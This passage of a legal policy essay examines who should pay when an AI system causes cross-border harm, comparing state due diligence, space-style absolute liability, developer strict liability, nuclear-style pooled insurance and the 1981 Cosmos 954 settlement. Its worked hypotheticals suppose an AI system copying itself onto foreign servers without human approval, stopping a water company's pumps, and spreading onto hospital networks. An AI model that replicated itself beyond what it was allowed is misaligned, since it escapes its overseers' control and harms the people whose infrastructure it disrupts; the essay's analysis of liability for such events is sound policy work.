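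The articles cover only activities that threaten harm through their physical consequences, and it is debatable whether a program crossing a network qualifies. Coco and Dias answer that customary law is broader and has covered some non-physical losses, such as lost revenue and the cost of relocating people. The articles are also still a draft. The International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, a record last updated in 2015, lists no treaty based on them, so they bind states only where they reflect customary law.

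### The climate opinion of 2025

The customary duty gained authority in July 2025, when the International Court of Justice issued *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*, a unanimous advisory opinion requested by the UN General Assembly. The Court found that states must protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions. This includes regulating private companies, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *ICJ issues landmark Advisory Opinion on States’ legal obligations*. The wrongful act is the state's failure to regulate with due diligence, not the emission itself. A company's emissions therefore do not count as the state's own conduct, whereas a company's space activities do on Cheng's reading of Article VI.

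The Court rejected some high-emitting countries' argument that the climate treaties took precedence in defining their duties, according to IISD's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025). By analogy, a weak AI treaty might not release its members from the general duty of prevention. The Court also found that states owe this duty to the international community as a whole, as Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* reports. If the same is true for AI, even a state with no damage to claim for could object to another state's lax supervision of its developers.

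The opinion is not binding, and it concerns the environment. A court would have to go a step further to apply it to software.

### Does the right to life already require AI regulation?

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that human rights law already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause a catastrophe. Its premise is that AI could threaten human survival, though nobody knows how likely this is. Under the precautionary principle, states should not postpone action against serious or irreversible harm merely because the science is uncertain.

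Druzin and colleagues argue that this principle has spread from environmental law into the right to life. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, adopted General Comment 36. It requires states to protect life against reasonably foreseeable threats, and a state can violate this duty even if nobody dies. The duty covers dangers from private companies and natural disasters, so it should also cover an AI system that no human controls. The European Court of Human Rights requires states, among other things, to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities. Druzin and colleagues conclude that states must do the same for AI.

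Extending precaution to AI is the weakest step. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge in their notes that a World Trade Organization panel said in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized the precautionary principle as general or customary law. They also cite the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, who would confine the principle to the environment. General Comment 36 endorses precaution in a passage about environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development. The Committee's comments are influential but do not bind states.

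Distant threats are also a problem. Druzin and colleagues rely on *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the Committee considered the danger that rising seas would pose to Torres Strait Islanders in 10 to 15 years. The Committee's majority found violations of other rights, but not of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. In 1997, the European Court similarly ruled against people who lived near a Swiss nuclear power station and wanted to challenge its licence, because they had not shown a specific and imminent danger.

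Foreign victims may also struggle to find a court that will hear their claims. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights accepted in 2017 that a state can be responsible for significant environmental damage abroad that originates in its territory. The European Court of Human Rights took a narrower view in *Duarte Agostinho* (2024), when it refused to let young people in Portugal sue 32 other countries over climate change. The United States, home to several leading AI developers, has not accepted the Inter-American Court's jurisdiction, and China has signed but not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Druzin and colleagues reply that the right to life is also customary law and binds every state. That establishes the duty, but victims still need a court with jurisdiction to enforce it.

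A narrower version of the argument is more convincing. The European Court has applied the duty to a waste site and a reservoir near people's homes, both known hazards that the authorities could regulate. A type of AI system that has already broken into outside computers is also a known hazard. A government that let companies run such systems without licensing or inspection would have a weak defence. But the right to life does not determine how strict the licensing must be. Courts let states choose how to meet the duty, and Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation to later research.

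### Why its supporters prefer it

Due diligence already exists in international law, so governments would not have to negotiate and ratify a new treaty. *Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Just Security article from the research group Partnership on AI, urges governments not to overlook existing law while they discuss new AI agreements. But it says international law only "arguably" imposes a duty of care on states where companies develop AI agents.

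International lawyers have applied old rules to new technology before. Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, formed the Oxford Process with other experts during the pandemic to clarify how international law applies to cyber operations. More than 100 leading figures in the field signed each of its statements, and the group plans to address AI, according to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*.

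In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (September 2026), Koh and Beatrice Walton called for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI, after AI company leaders had warned about the dangers of their own technology. Their call is compatible with either standard of liability, since a state could have a duty to regulate AI whether or not it also had to pay for accidents that were not its fault. Walton's earlier *Duties Owed* examined state-sponsored cyber attacks that are too minor to count as armed attacks, and discussed a duty to redress cross-border harm as well as a duty to prevent it.

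Supporters also value due diligence because it applies before any damage occurs. In an early draft commentary, the International Law Commission favored prevention because compensation often cannot restore what an accident has destroyed. The same reasoning applies to an AI system that has copied itself onto thousands of servers, since compensation would not remove it.

It is less clear that a state can breach the duty before damage occurs. Coco and Dias think that a state breaches the *Corfu Channel* rule only once someone violates another state's rights, and the no-harm rule only once harm has occurred and the state has failed to compensate the victim. On that reading, a government could ignore a developer's dangerous experiments for years without breaching the no-harm rule, as long as nobody abroad was harmed. Procedural duties partly fill this gap. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), the ICJ found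 that Uruguay had breached a treaty by failing to inform Argentina properly about two pulp mills on a shared river, even though Argentina had not proved unlawful pollution. The right to life would fill more of the gap if General Comment 36 is correct that a violation does not require a death.

Due diligence also rewards good regulation. Unlike under absolute liability, a government can avoid paying altogether by hiring competent inspectors and acting on what they find. But this works only if tribunals can tell effective supervision from good paperwork.

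### Proving what a foreign government knew

The main objection is that the victim's state would have to prove what a foreign government knew and did. The claimant would need the developer's records as well as the regulator's inspection reports, internal warnings and perhaps secret briefings. Marques (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace*, finds that the opacity of machine-learning systems complicates both causation and state responsibility. According to the article in Just Security, states are usually responsible for foreseeable harm, but an AI agent may act unpredictably.

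One reply is to shift the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues would make developers prove that their AI products are safe before selling them. They cite Judge Christopher Weeramantry, who dissented when the ICJ declined in 1995 to reopen New Zealand's case against French nuclear tests, and who reasoned that the party creating a danger often holds the information about it. But they concede that the idea lacks sufficient international support, and the ICJ held in *Pulp Mills* that a precautionary approach does not reverse the burden of proof.

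*Corfu Channel* offers a compromise on the burden of proof. The Court refused to shift the burden to Albania merely because the mines lay in its waters. But because a state controls the evidence on its own territory, the Court allowed Britain to rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence. It then inferred that Albania knew about the mines, partly from Albania's close watch on the channel. A tribunal could similarly infer that a home state knew about an AI system's dangers if the state's inspectors were working at the developer's offices when the system failed a safety test.

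Another reply is to require disclosure. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) proposes that AI developers keep thorough safety documentation, a practice borrowed from fields such as nuclear energy and aviation software. If developers had to file these records with a regulator, a claimant would at least know which documents to request. The Commission's articles already provide for exchanges of information, but they allow a state to withhold data vital to national security or to protecting industrial secrets. Many of the most useful AI safety records could fall under one of these exceptions. If the two states cannot agree within six months on how to settle their dispute, either may demand an impartial fact-finding commission, but its findings would not bind them.

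A treaty could go further and let a tribunal presume carelessness whenever a home state refused to open its files. That would solve much of the problem, but due diligence would lose the advantage of needing no new agreement.

### One accident under both standards

Suppose states A and B have both accepted a red line against AI systems copying themselves without human approval. A developer in state A passes every test and inspection A's law requires. Six weeks after release, its system copies itself onto servers in B, and the copies overload a water company's computers. The pumps stop, dozens of people fall ill, and the damage comes to $60 million.

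Under absolute liability, B must prove the crossing, the damage, the causal link and A's status as the home state. A then pays $60 million regardless of its tests and inspections, though it may recover some of the money from the developer.

Under due diligence, B has to prove the same facts and also that A was careless. The developer's clean record does not settle whether A was careless, because A chose the tests. If those tests were the best available and the inspectors ran them competently, A has done its duty and owes nothing. Coco and Dias write at one point that states are liable for "any use of AI in their territory" that causes significant harm abroad. Taken literally, that would make A pay, but it conflicts with their view that a state need only do what is feasible.

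Now suppose that a year earlier another system had passed the same tests and then copied itself, and researchers had published the reason. A should have known the tests no longer worked, so it breached its duty by continuing to rely on them. B might still not receive its $60 million, because it would also have to show that better tests would have prevented the accident. The ICJ applied a demanding version of this requirement in 2007. It found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but it awarded Bosnia no compensation for that breach because the evidence did not show that Serbia could have averted the genocide by doing its duty.

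A's conduct after the escape matters too. Once B reports the copies, A knows about them. If A then waits two weeks before ordering the developer to help remove them, B has a much stronger claim for the harm done in those two weeks, even if A's original tests were faultless.

Under due diligence, the people who fell ill have no claim against A if it did everything right. A United Nations note quotes Robert Rosenstock, a former member of the International Law Commission, as observing that the law of state responsibility does not cover acts that are "not wrongful and are conducted with due care" but still cause harm. The Commission put the subject on its agenda in 1978 and finished its work in 2006 with draft principles on who should bear the loss. According to the Commission's commentary, these principles leave intact any claim against a state that breached its duty of prevention. For other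 accidents, they place liability mainly on the operator of the hazardous activity, without requiring proof of fault.

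## The case for making the developer pay first

The International Law Commission's 2006 principles on allocating loss aim to secure "prompt and adequate compensation" for victims of cross-border accidents. The operator, meaning whoever commands or controls the hazardous activity when the accident happens, should pay first. The state that hosts the activity should require the operator to carry insurance or other financial security and, in suitable cases, set up an industry-wide fund. If this money runs out, the state should ensure that more becomes available. Foreign victims should be able to use its courts on much the same terms as its own residents. The principles are not binding, though the UN General Assembly commended them to governments.

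Under a similar order for AI, the developer would pay first and the home state last. People who favour this can accept most of the case for absolute liability, including that victims should not have to prove fault, but they disagree with it about whom victims should sue.

### Why the developer

A developer designs the system, decides when to release it and keeps the revenue. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, reviews economic research finding that developers can usually prevent harm more cheaply than anyone else. A business that only runs the system can do less to prevent harm as the system becomes more autonomous. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI on SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, makes the standard economic argument that companies do too much of a risky activity when other people bear part of its cost.

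American law already lets victims sue a careless developer. But *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that a negligence rule may discourage companies from investigating the dangers of their own models, because the records could later help a plaintiff. Strict liability weakens that motive, since the company is liable regardless of what its records show. Courts could impose it by treating frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, but they rarely add activities to that category, and they usually stop applying the rule to manufacturers once a product has left their control, so a legislature would probably have to act.

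Supporters also object to making taxpayers cover a private risk. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, compares AI with vaccines. During the pandemic, international schemes compensated people injured by vaccines without requiring proof of fault. Vaccination protects the public, but companies develop AI mostly for profit, so a state-backed scheme could let them keep the profits while the public covered the losses. Tran finds that many scholars support no-fault compensation for AI harms, but far fewer want the state to fund all of it unless the government is closely involved in the risky activity or benefits directly from it.

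Finally, a person who can sue the developer does not need a government's help. Under the Liability Convention, a state may decline to press its citizens' claims because it wants good relations with the launching State.

### A model bill for American states

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a model bill for state legislatures called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. The bill declares the development, training and release of a frontier AI model abnormally dangerous and makes the developer strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The developer cannot defend itself by showing that the model acted autonomously or contrary to its design.

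The bill covers companies that have conducted or directed a training run of more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations and that develop, maintain or control a frontier model. It also covers a parent company with day-to-day authority over the work, but not passive investors. If several such developers contributed to a model, a victim may claim the whole sum from any of them, and they then divide the cost according to how much each contributed to the harm. Independent businesses that deploy the model, cloud providers, universities and ordinary users owe nothing under the bill, though other laws still apply to them. For these claims, the bill also voids the contract clauses that developers often use to pass liability to their customers.

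Catastrophic harm means at least 100 deaths, at least 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths and injuries from separate incidents count together if they come from one developer's models within 12 months. A chatbot whose medical advice killed 100 people over a year could qualify, although it crossed no red line. The escaped system that stopped a foreign water company's pumps probably would not, because the harm it did falls below the numerical thresholds and the infrastructure category covers only systems vital to the United States or to the state that enacts the bill.

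A developer that publishes its model's weights is liable for catastrophic harm from any deployment or modified version for five years after release. The liability covers only "reasonably foreseeable" harm, so a court would have to decide what the developer should have expected, and the parties might argue over much the same evidence as in a negligence case. The time limit also favors developers, because people can keep running a downloaded model indefinitely but the provision doesn't cover harm after the fifth year.

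The bill lets anyone who suffers catastrophic harm sue, alone or in a class action, within six years of when they discovered the injury or should have. The state's attorney general may also sue for civil penalties and court orders. The bill does not exclude foreigners, and it applies if the model was available in the enacting state, even if the damage happened elsewhere. As worded, it could therefore let a hospital abroad sue without going through its government.

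The bill's main weakness is that it doesn't require developers to carry insurance or show proof of funds. It also doesn't cap damages. In its summary, the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) warns of harm on a scale that "no victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb". A developer may be unable to absorb it either, in which case plaintiffs could recover only what the company has left.

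No legislature appears to have introduced the bill by early December 2026, but lawmakers have proposed other ways to make developers pay. A 2025 bill before the Rhode Island Legislature would hold developers responsible for accidental harm. In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

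An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would do roughly the reverse. It would protect developers from liability for disasters of a similar size if they had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. OpenAI supported it in April 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

### How the nuclear conventions divide a loss

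The governments that drafted the nuclear liability treaties had to plan for a private company that could cause more damage than it could pay for. The two main treaties are the Paris Convention of 1960, whose members are mostly in western Europe, and the Vienna Convention of 1963, which is open to countries worldwide.

The Paris and Vienna conventions on nuclear liability make the operator of a nuclear installation solely liable for an accident, without proof of fault. If a supplier's defective valve causes the accident, the victims still claim from the operator. This rule, called channelling, spares victims from having to work out which of many companies made the mistake. The operator must carry insurance or other cover. It remains liable after a terrorist attack, but not for damage caused directly by armed conflict. Under the current Paris rules, victims have 30 years to claim for death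 or injury and 10 years for other damage.

The money comes in layers. Tran gives the current amounts under the Paris Convention and the Brussels convention that supplements it:

1. The operator's insurance provides at least €700 million.
2. The state where the installation stands provides another €500 million.
3. The member states together provide a further €300 million.

The total is €1.5 billion. A member state may make its operators liable for more than the minimum, and Germany does not cap their liability. The Vienna Convention lets each state choose its own limit above a set minimum.

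The United States built its domestic system under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Private insurers now cover about the first $500 million of an accident, and the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026). Reactor owners pay into this second layer only after an accident, wherever it happens. The Act limits the industry's liability to the sum of the first two layers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* assigns the third layer to the government, but the Act commits Congress only to consider what further compensation is necessary.

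### What carries over to AI

*Catastrophic Liability* considers nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, though it accepts that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear. Trout would copy most of the American system of nuclear liability. Developers would have strict, exclusive and capped liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", which are events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. They would also have to insure against that liability.

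Channelling is harder to transfer to AI. A nuclear operator owns and runs a large plant, but an AI system may pass from its developer to a company that modifies it and then to a customer that runs it. Tran notes that many of these businesses are too small to bear a catastrophic loss, and thinks that identifying the right party to hold liable may be close to infeasible. Trout and the Future of Life Institute both choose the developer, which usually has the most money and knows the model best. Under the International Law Commission's definition, however, the operator might be a customer who controls an AI agent when it causes damage, or a thief running a stolen copy. A treaty meant to make developers pay would therefore have to name them as the liable party.

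Exclusive liability also raises a moral objection. According to Tran, Germany and Austria objected during the drafting of the Paris Convention that channelling stops victims from holding a negligent supplier to account. With AI, a customer who recklessly switched off a system's safeguards might pay nothing. The Future of Life Institute's bill avoids this by leaving other claims intact, but insurers then face more lawsuits over the same accident. Trout supports exclusivity because it prevents those extra lawsuits.

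The industry-wide layer may help more by preventing accidents than by raising money. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares safety practices. Trout describes how, when one utility ignored its warnings, the institute got the top executives dismissed by showing those warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator. Companies that must pay for one another's accidents have a reason to accept such inspections.

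AI has far fewer companies than the nuclear industry to share the cost of an accident. A $13 billion pool split among more than 90 American reactors comes to about $140 million each. If five AI developers formed a pool of the same size, each would owe $2.6 billion for a rival's accident. They would also have to let inspectors chosen by their competitors examine some of their most valuable secrets.

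### A €10 billion loss under both models

Suppose a developer in state A carries €700 million of insurance and has €2 billion of other assets that a court could seize. Its system crosses a red line and causes €10 billion of damage, all in state B. The table shows how the loss would be divided, in billions of euros, under a treaty with the Paris and Brussels layers and under a treaty that copies the space rule.

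| Who bears the loss | Nuclear model, developer's liability capped at its insurance | Nuclear model, no cap on the developer | Space model, with full recourse against the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's insurer | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Developer's other assets | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| State A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.3 |
| Member states' pool | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Victims in state B | 8.5 | 6.5 | 0 |

Under the capped nuclear model, the developer loses nothing beyond its premiums and the victims bear 85% of the damage. Without the cap, the developer goes bankrupt and the victims still bear most of the loss. Under the space model, A pays B €10 billion and then recovers what it can from the insurer and the developer. If A's law allowed recourse only up to the insured sum, as Dutch space law does, A's taxpayers would bear €9.3 billion.

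Suppose the developer pays first and A guarantees the rest without limit. The victims collect €2.7 billion from the insurer and the developer, and €7.3 billion from A. The final shares are the same as under the space model, but the victims have to pursue the developer, perhaps through a long bankruptcy, before A pays. A treaty could shorten the wait by making A pay first and take over the victims' claims, but that would be very close to the space rule.

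The two camps therefore disagree largely about the size of the guarantee. A guarantor that caps its guarantee at €500 million protects its taxpayers but leaves victims without full compensation. A guarantor with no cap faces almost the same debt as a launching State, plus the claims of victims in A, whom the space rule excludes.

Japan's experience suggests that a government may have to provide the money even without a formal guarantee. Japanese law made Tokyo Electric Power liable without limit for the 2011 Fukushima accident but required only 120 billion yen of cover for the site. Compensation has passed 10 trillion yen. The government supplied the funds through a public body, which nuclear companies are repaying over many years. It also took control of Tokyo Electric Power in 2012.

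### Caps, insurance and the state's implied promise

Trout argues that bankruptcy already caps what a company can lose, in response to the concern that a legal cap could invite carelessness because the company does not pay for damage above it. A legal cap well above the developer's assets, with compulsory insurance up to that amount, would therefore make more money available to pay for damage than unlimited liability without insurance. Trout also doubts that raising the cap much beyond about $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would mainly make them do less.

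Insurance should also affect developers who underestimate the danger. The company most confident in its model's safety may be the first to release it, even if that company is wrong. The prospect of a distant lawsuit will not deter it, but the company has to pay an insurance premium now, at a price set by the insurer.

All this depends on insurers selling enough cover. After almost seven decades of experience, American nuclear operators can buy only about $500 million each. A $200 billion cap would be 400 times as large. Insurers are becoming wary of even much smaller AI risks. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that some have begun to exclude AI from their policies, which gives specialist firms an opening. In February 2026, S&P Global cited a report that American International Group, W. R. Berkley and Great American had asked regulators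 to let them limit their liability for AI claims. A legislature could set the cap at whatever insurers would sell, but a lower cap would weaken the developer's incentive.

The state can fill the gap and charge for doing so. Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that governments cannot credibly promise to abandon disaster victims or let a critical industry collapse. If they provide this protection for free, companies take less care, which economists call charity hazard. Trout favours compulsory cover from a specialised insurer or an industry mutual, and would not let a developer rely solely on an insurer it owns.

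For risks too large to insure, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government indemnify developers in return for fees based on each developer's risk, and spend the fees on research to reduce those risks. The fees would partly address the complaint about taxpayers. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the nuclear scheme has earned the US government a modest profit, though it has never had to pay for an accident on the scale of Fukushima. For AI, the government would have to price a catastrophe that has never happened, and a government keen to help its developers would be tempted to set the price too low.

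### Suing a developer in another country

A victim in state B who wins in court there may find that the developer has no assets in B. The victim then has to ask a court in state A to enforce the judgment, and that court may refuse, for example because it thinks B's court had no jurisdiction over the developer. Suing in A from the start can also fail. After the 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide subsidiary's plant in Bhopal, India, victims sued the parent company in the United States, but in 1986 a federal judge in New York dismissed the case, reasoning that Indian courts were the better place for it. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that lawsuits become harder when an AI system injures many people across several jurisdictions.

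The nuclear treaties largely solve this problem among their members. The courts of the country where the accident happened normally hear all the claims, and the other members must enforce their judgments. An AI accident may have no clear location, since the developer, the server and the damage can be in three different countries. A treaty could assign claims to the courts of the developer's home state, where the developer's assets are likely to be. Foreign victims would then depend on judges in a country that might want to protect a leading company.

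Domestic law can make a foreign developer easier to sue, but not necessarily easier to collect from. The AI LEAD Act, in the text published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, would require foreign AI providers to register an agent in the United States. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, the bill would also let a company that merely deploys a system ask a court to dismiss it from the case if the developer is available and solvent. Plaintiffs could therefore still pursue the deployer if the developer had vanished or gone bankrupt. A treaty that channelled all liability to the developer would remove the deployer as a second defendant.

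If the developer belongs to a government, state immunity may block the claim. A home state could also protect a private developer with a law like the Illinois bill. The nuclear conventions address both problems by requiring member states to provide the agreed remedy and barring them from claiming immunity from suit, though members can still resist seizure of their assets. The conventions bind only governments that join them. The Soviet Union, which owned and ran the Chernobyl plant, had joined neither convention when the reactor exploded in 1986, and it paid no compensation to victims in other countries.

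## What happened when Canada claimed for Cosmos 954

In January 1978, Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite powered by a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada. Both countries had joined the Liability Convention, and Canada claimed about C$6 million under it for the harm. The Soviet Union paid half in 1981, five years before Chernobyl. The case is the only direct evidence of what a government gets when it tries to use absolute state liability.

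### The crash and the search

The Soviet Union launched Cosmos 954 on September 18, 1977. *After the Fall* (Schwartz and Berlin, 1982) reports that the satellite began to behave abnormally within weeks. On January 24, 1978, it re-entered the atmosphere off Canada's west coast and scattered radioactive debris over parts of the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. *Nuclear Powered Satellites* (Galloway, 1979) compares the area to Austria in size.

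*Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), on the website of the Japanese space agency JAXA, reproduces Canada's Statement of Claim. The Statement gives Canada's version of events but quotes the Soviet replies at some length. The Soviet government gave Canada no warning. Later on the day of the crash, its ambassador in Ottawa said that his government had expected the satellite to come down that day and that some parts might land near the Aleutian Islands, off Alaska. He expected no sizeable hazard, because the reactor was designed to be completely destroyed on re-entry, and he offered to send specialists to help.

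Canadian officials wanted information about the reactor more than they wanted specialists. They questioned the Soviet ambassador on January 24 and repeated their questions on January 27, February 8, February 28 and April 13. The Soviet embassy gave some answers on March 21, eight weeks after the crash, and more useful ones on May 31. By then the first and most expensive phase of the search was over. Under absolute liability, Canada did not have to prove why the reactor had failed to burn up, but the rule did not help searchers get the answers in time.

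Canada accepted help from the United States instead. Minutes after tracking stations confirmed the re-entry, President Jimmy Carter called Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau to repeat an American offer of technical assistance. Schwartz and Berlin think the Soviet government may have suspected that the search was partly an attempt to learn how the satellite was built. They found nothing to suggest that intelligence gathering made up a substantial part of the costs Canada claimed, and they add that such costs would have been inadmissible.

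The Canadian Armed Forces and the Atomic Energy Control Board searched for debris from the air and on the ground in Operation Morning Light. The first phase lasted until April 20 and the second until October 15, with a break for the spring thaw. They recovered about 65 kilograms of debris. All but two of the fragments were radioactive, and some could have killed a person who handled them. In 1982 nobody yet knew where much of the reactor core had gone. Inuit residents of Baker Lake, at one end of the debris trail, asked a visiting officer what the radiation would do to the caribou, to the fish and to them.

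Canada had little trouble proving where the debris came from. One fragment had Cyrillic lettering, and tests at a nuclear laboratory in Manitoba confirmed that the material was highly radioactive. Most importantly, the Soviet government admitted it. Academician Fedorov, a Soviet scientist, did so before a UN subcommittee on February 14, 1978, and the Soviet embassy accepted in a note of May 31 that the debris in the Northwest Territories was from Cosmos 954. The hospital or water company making a claim over an escaped AI system could not count on either a labelled fragment or an admission.

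### Why Canada claimed less than half of what it spent

The Statement of Claim gives the costs to the cent:

| Phase of the search | Spent (C$) | Claimed (C$) | Share claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 24 to April 20, 1978 | 12,048,239.11 | 4,414,348.86 | 37% |
| April 21 to October 15, 1978 | 1,921,904.55 | 1,626,825.84 | 85% |
| Total | 13,970,143.66 | 6,041,174.70 | 43% |

Canada claimed only its incremental costs, the ones it would not have had without the crash. The Press (1979), a New Zealand newspaper, reported that these were believed to include extra travel, overtime and equipment rental, but not regular salaries or the use of equipment the government already owned. The first phase probably relied more on salaried staff and government-owned equipment, which would explain why Canada claimed a much smaller share of that phase's cost.

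*Liability for Damage Caused by Space Debris* (1989), a note in the *Canadian Yearbook of International Law*, attributes the choice to a strict reading of Article XII of the Convention. Article XII requires compensation that restores victims to the position they would have been in without the damage, and Canada would have paid its soldiers even if the satellite had not crashed. In its Statement of Claim, Canada also said it had included only costs that were reasonable, directly caused by the crash and possible to calculate with reasonable certainty.

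The claim was modest in other ways too. American help cost about $3 million, of which $2 million was incremental. The United States had never made repayment a condition, and Canada left the whole sum out of its claim. Canada also did not ask for interest, but it reserved the right to do so if the dispute went to a Claims Commission and the Commission awarded it money.

Canada presented the claim on January 23, 1979. Schwartz and Berlin give March 23 in their main text, but their footnote dates the Statement of Claim to January 23, and The Press reported the claim on January 25. *Canada* (1979), the reprint of the claim in *International Legal Materials*, shows that Canada sent a diplomatic note on January 23 and another on March 15. The second note enclosed the schedule of second-phase costs and a list of the debris. It also reported a lower second-phase cost than the Statement of Claim,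 so the true total was slightly below C$13.97 million.

The Convention gives a state one year to claim. Canada had known from the first day whose satellite it was, so its deadline was January 24, 1979, and it filed its claim the day before.

### Canada's legal arguments

Canada mainly argued that the debris had damaged property within the meaning of the Convention. Although the crash had flattened no buildings and injured nobody, Canada contended that radioactive fragments lying in unknown places had made part of its territory unfit for use, and that the Soviet Union was therefore absolutely liable under Article II.

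The space lawyer Peter Haanappel disagreed. He thought that the debris had done no measurable damage to the environment and that Canada had spent its money on preventing harm that might never have happened. He thought the Convention clearly did not cover such spending.

Schwartz and Berlin answer him with a story about two invented countries, Chelm and Largovia. While practising how to lay land mines, a brigade from Chelm accidentally crosses the border. Afterwards it cannot say where in Largovia it laid mines, or how many. Largovia sweeps the whole area and finds only a few. If Largovia had known where they were, it could have fenced off those spots and used the rest. Instead, all the land was less useful until the sweep was finished, so all of it was damaged. Schwartz and Berlin would make Chelm pay for the entire sweep even if it had turned up no mines.

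Schwartz and Berlin's answer works well for Canada, where the searchers found lethal fragments. It is harder to accept when a search finds nothing, because the claimant decides how much to spend on a danger that did not exist. They limit the argument to cases where there is sound reason to fear harm, which helps, but the two governments would probably disagree about whether the reason was sound. A country that searched its hospital networks for copies of an escaped AI system would be in Largovia's position, and its claim might consist almost entirely of search costs.

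Canada also argued that it had been obliged to limit the harm. Under general principles of international law, an injured state must take reasonable steps to stop its losses from growing, and it can recover the cost of those steps. Canada said that its domestic law required the clean-up too, and it read Article VI of the Convention as requiring claimants to take reasonable care. This was a generous reading, because Article VI only provides a defence in cases of gross negligence or intended harm.

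Schwartz and Berlin would let a state recover the cost of preventing damage from a clear and imminent threat, even if no damage had yet occurred. They compare this to a homeowner who digs a trench to stop an approaching fire, and see no reason why the person who started the fire should pay for a burned house but not for the trench. They would not let a state recover the cost of standing precautions, such as a permanent team kept ready for falling satellites, because nobody could say how much of the team's budget each launching State should pay.

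Canada also relied separately on Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty, which makes launching States liable for damage but does not define the term. A broader meaning of damage might have covered what the Convention did not. Schwartz and Berlin doubt that this argument would have worked, because governments had negotiated the Convention to fill in the details of Article VII, and a state that used the Convention's advantages could hardly escape its limits by going back to the older treaty.

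Canada's boldest claim about the crash itself was that the satellite had violated Canadian sovereignty merely by entering the country's airspace and landing on its soil. This argument did not require Canada to show any damage. Schwartz and Berlin call it extremely weak. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which concerned fumes that drifted from a Canadian smelter into Washington State, the tribunal required an injury of "serious consequence". Canada had won $25,000 from the United States without suffering a financial loss, after an American revenue ship sank the *I'm Alone*, a Canadian vessel carrying smuggled liquor. But the Americans had sunk that ship on purpose, while the Soviet Union had not meant its satellite to land in Canada.

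In its reply of May 2, 1979, the Soviet government pointed out that the space treaties require states to return astronauts and, on request, space objects that land on their territory. Schwartz and Berlin take this as evidence that states had agreed to tolerate accidental landings. They think a narrower sovereignty argument was stronger: Canada had the right to decide what level of radiation its people should live with, and the debris had taken that decision away. But they conclude that the Convention's closed definition of damage would have excluded this claim.

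Canada's last argument was that absolute liability had become a general principle of law for activities with a high degree of risk, because it appeared in so many treaties. The International Court of Justice applies general principles as a source of law, and they bind states regardless of which treaties they have signed. If Canada was right, a state might already owe compensation for a disaster caused by a sufficiently dangerous AI system, even without an AI treaty. But most of the treaties that impose absolute liability do not place it on states. The nuclear conventions, for instance, make the plant's operator strictly liable. Such treaties are decent evidence for a general principle that someone must pay without proof of fault, but much weaker evidence that a government must pay.

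No court or commission ruled on these arguments. The Soviet government had accepted that the debris was its own, and everything else was left to negotiation.

### A payment without an admission

The negotiators met in February, June and November 1980. Either side could request a Claims Commission after a year of diplomacy, and that year was ending at about the time of the first meeting, since Canada had sent its last schedules in March 1979. The prospect of a commission may have persuaded the Soviet side to negotiate, though this is only an inference from the dates. Canada had considered a commission, because its Statement of Claim reserved the right to recover the costs of one.

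On April 2, 1981, Canada and the Soviet Union signed a Protocol in Moscow. In its three short articles, the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3,000,000, Canada agreed to accept it "in full and final settlement of all matters connected with the disintegration" of the satellite, and both agreed that the Protocol would take effect at once (Government of Canada, 1981). The Protocol contains no admission of liability and no mention of the Liability Convention.

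Canada received 49.7% of what it had claimed and about 21% of what it had spent. By settling "all matters", it also gave up the right, reserved in its Statement of Claim, to ask for more if further damage came to light, even though much of the reactor core was still missing.

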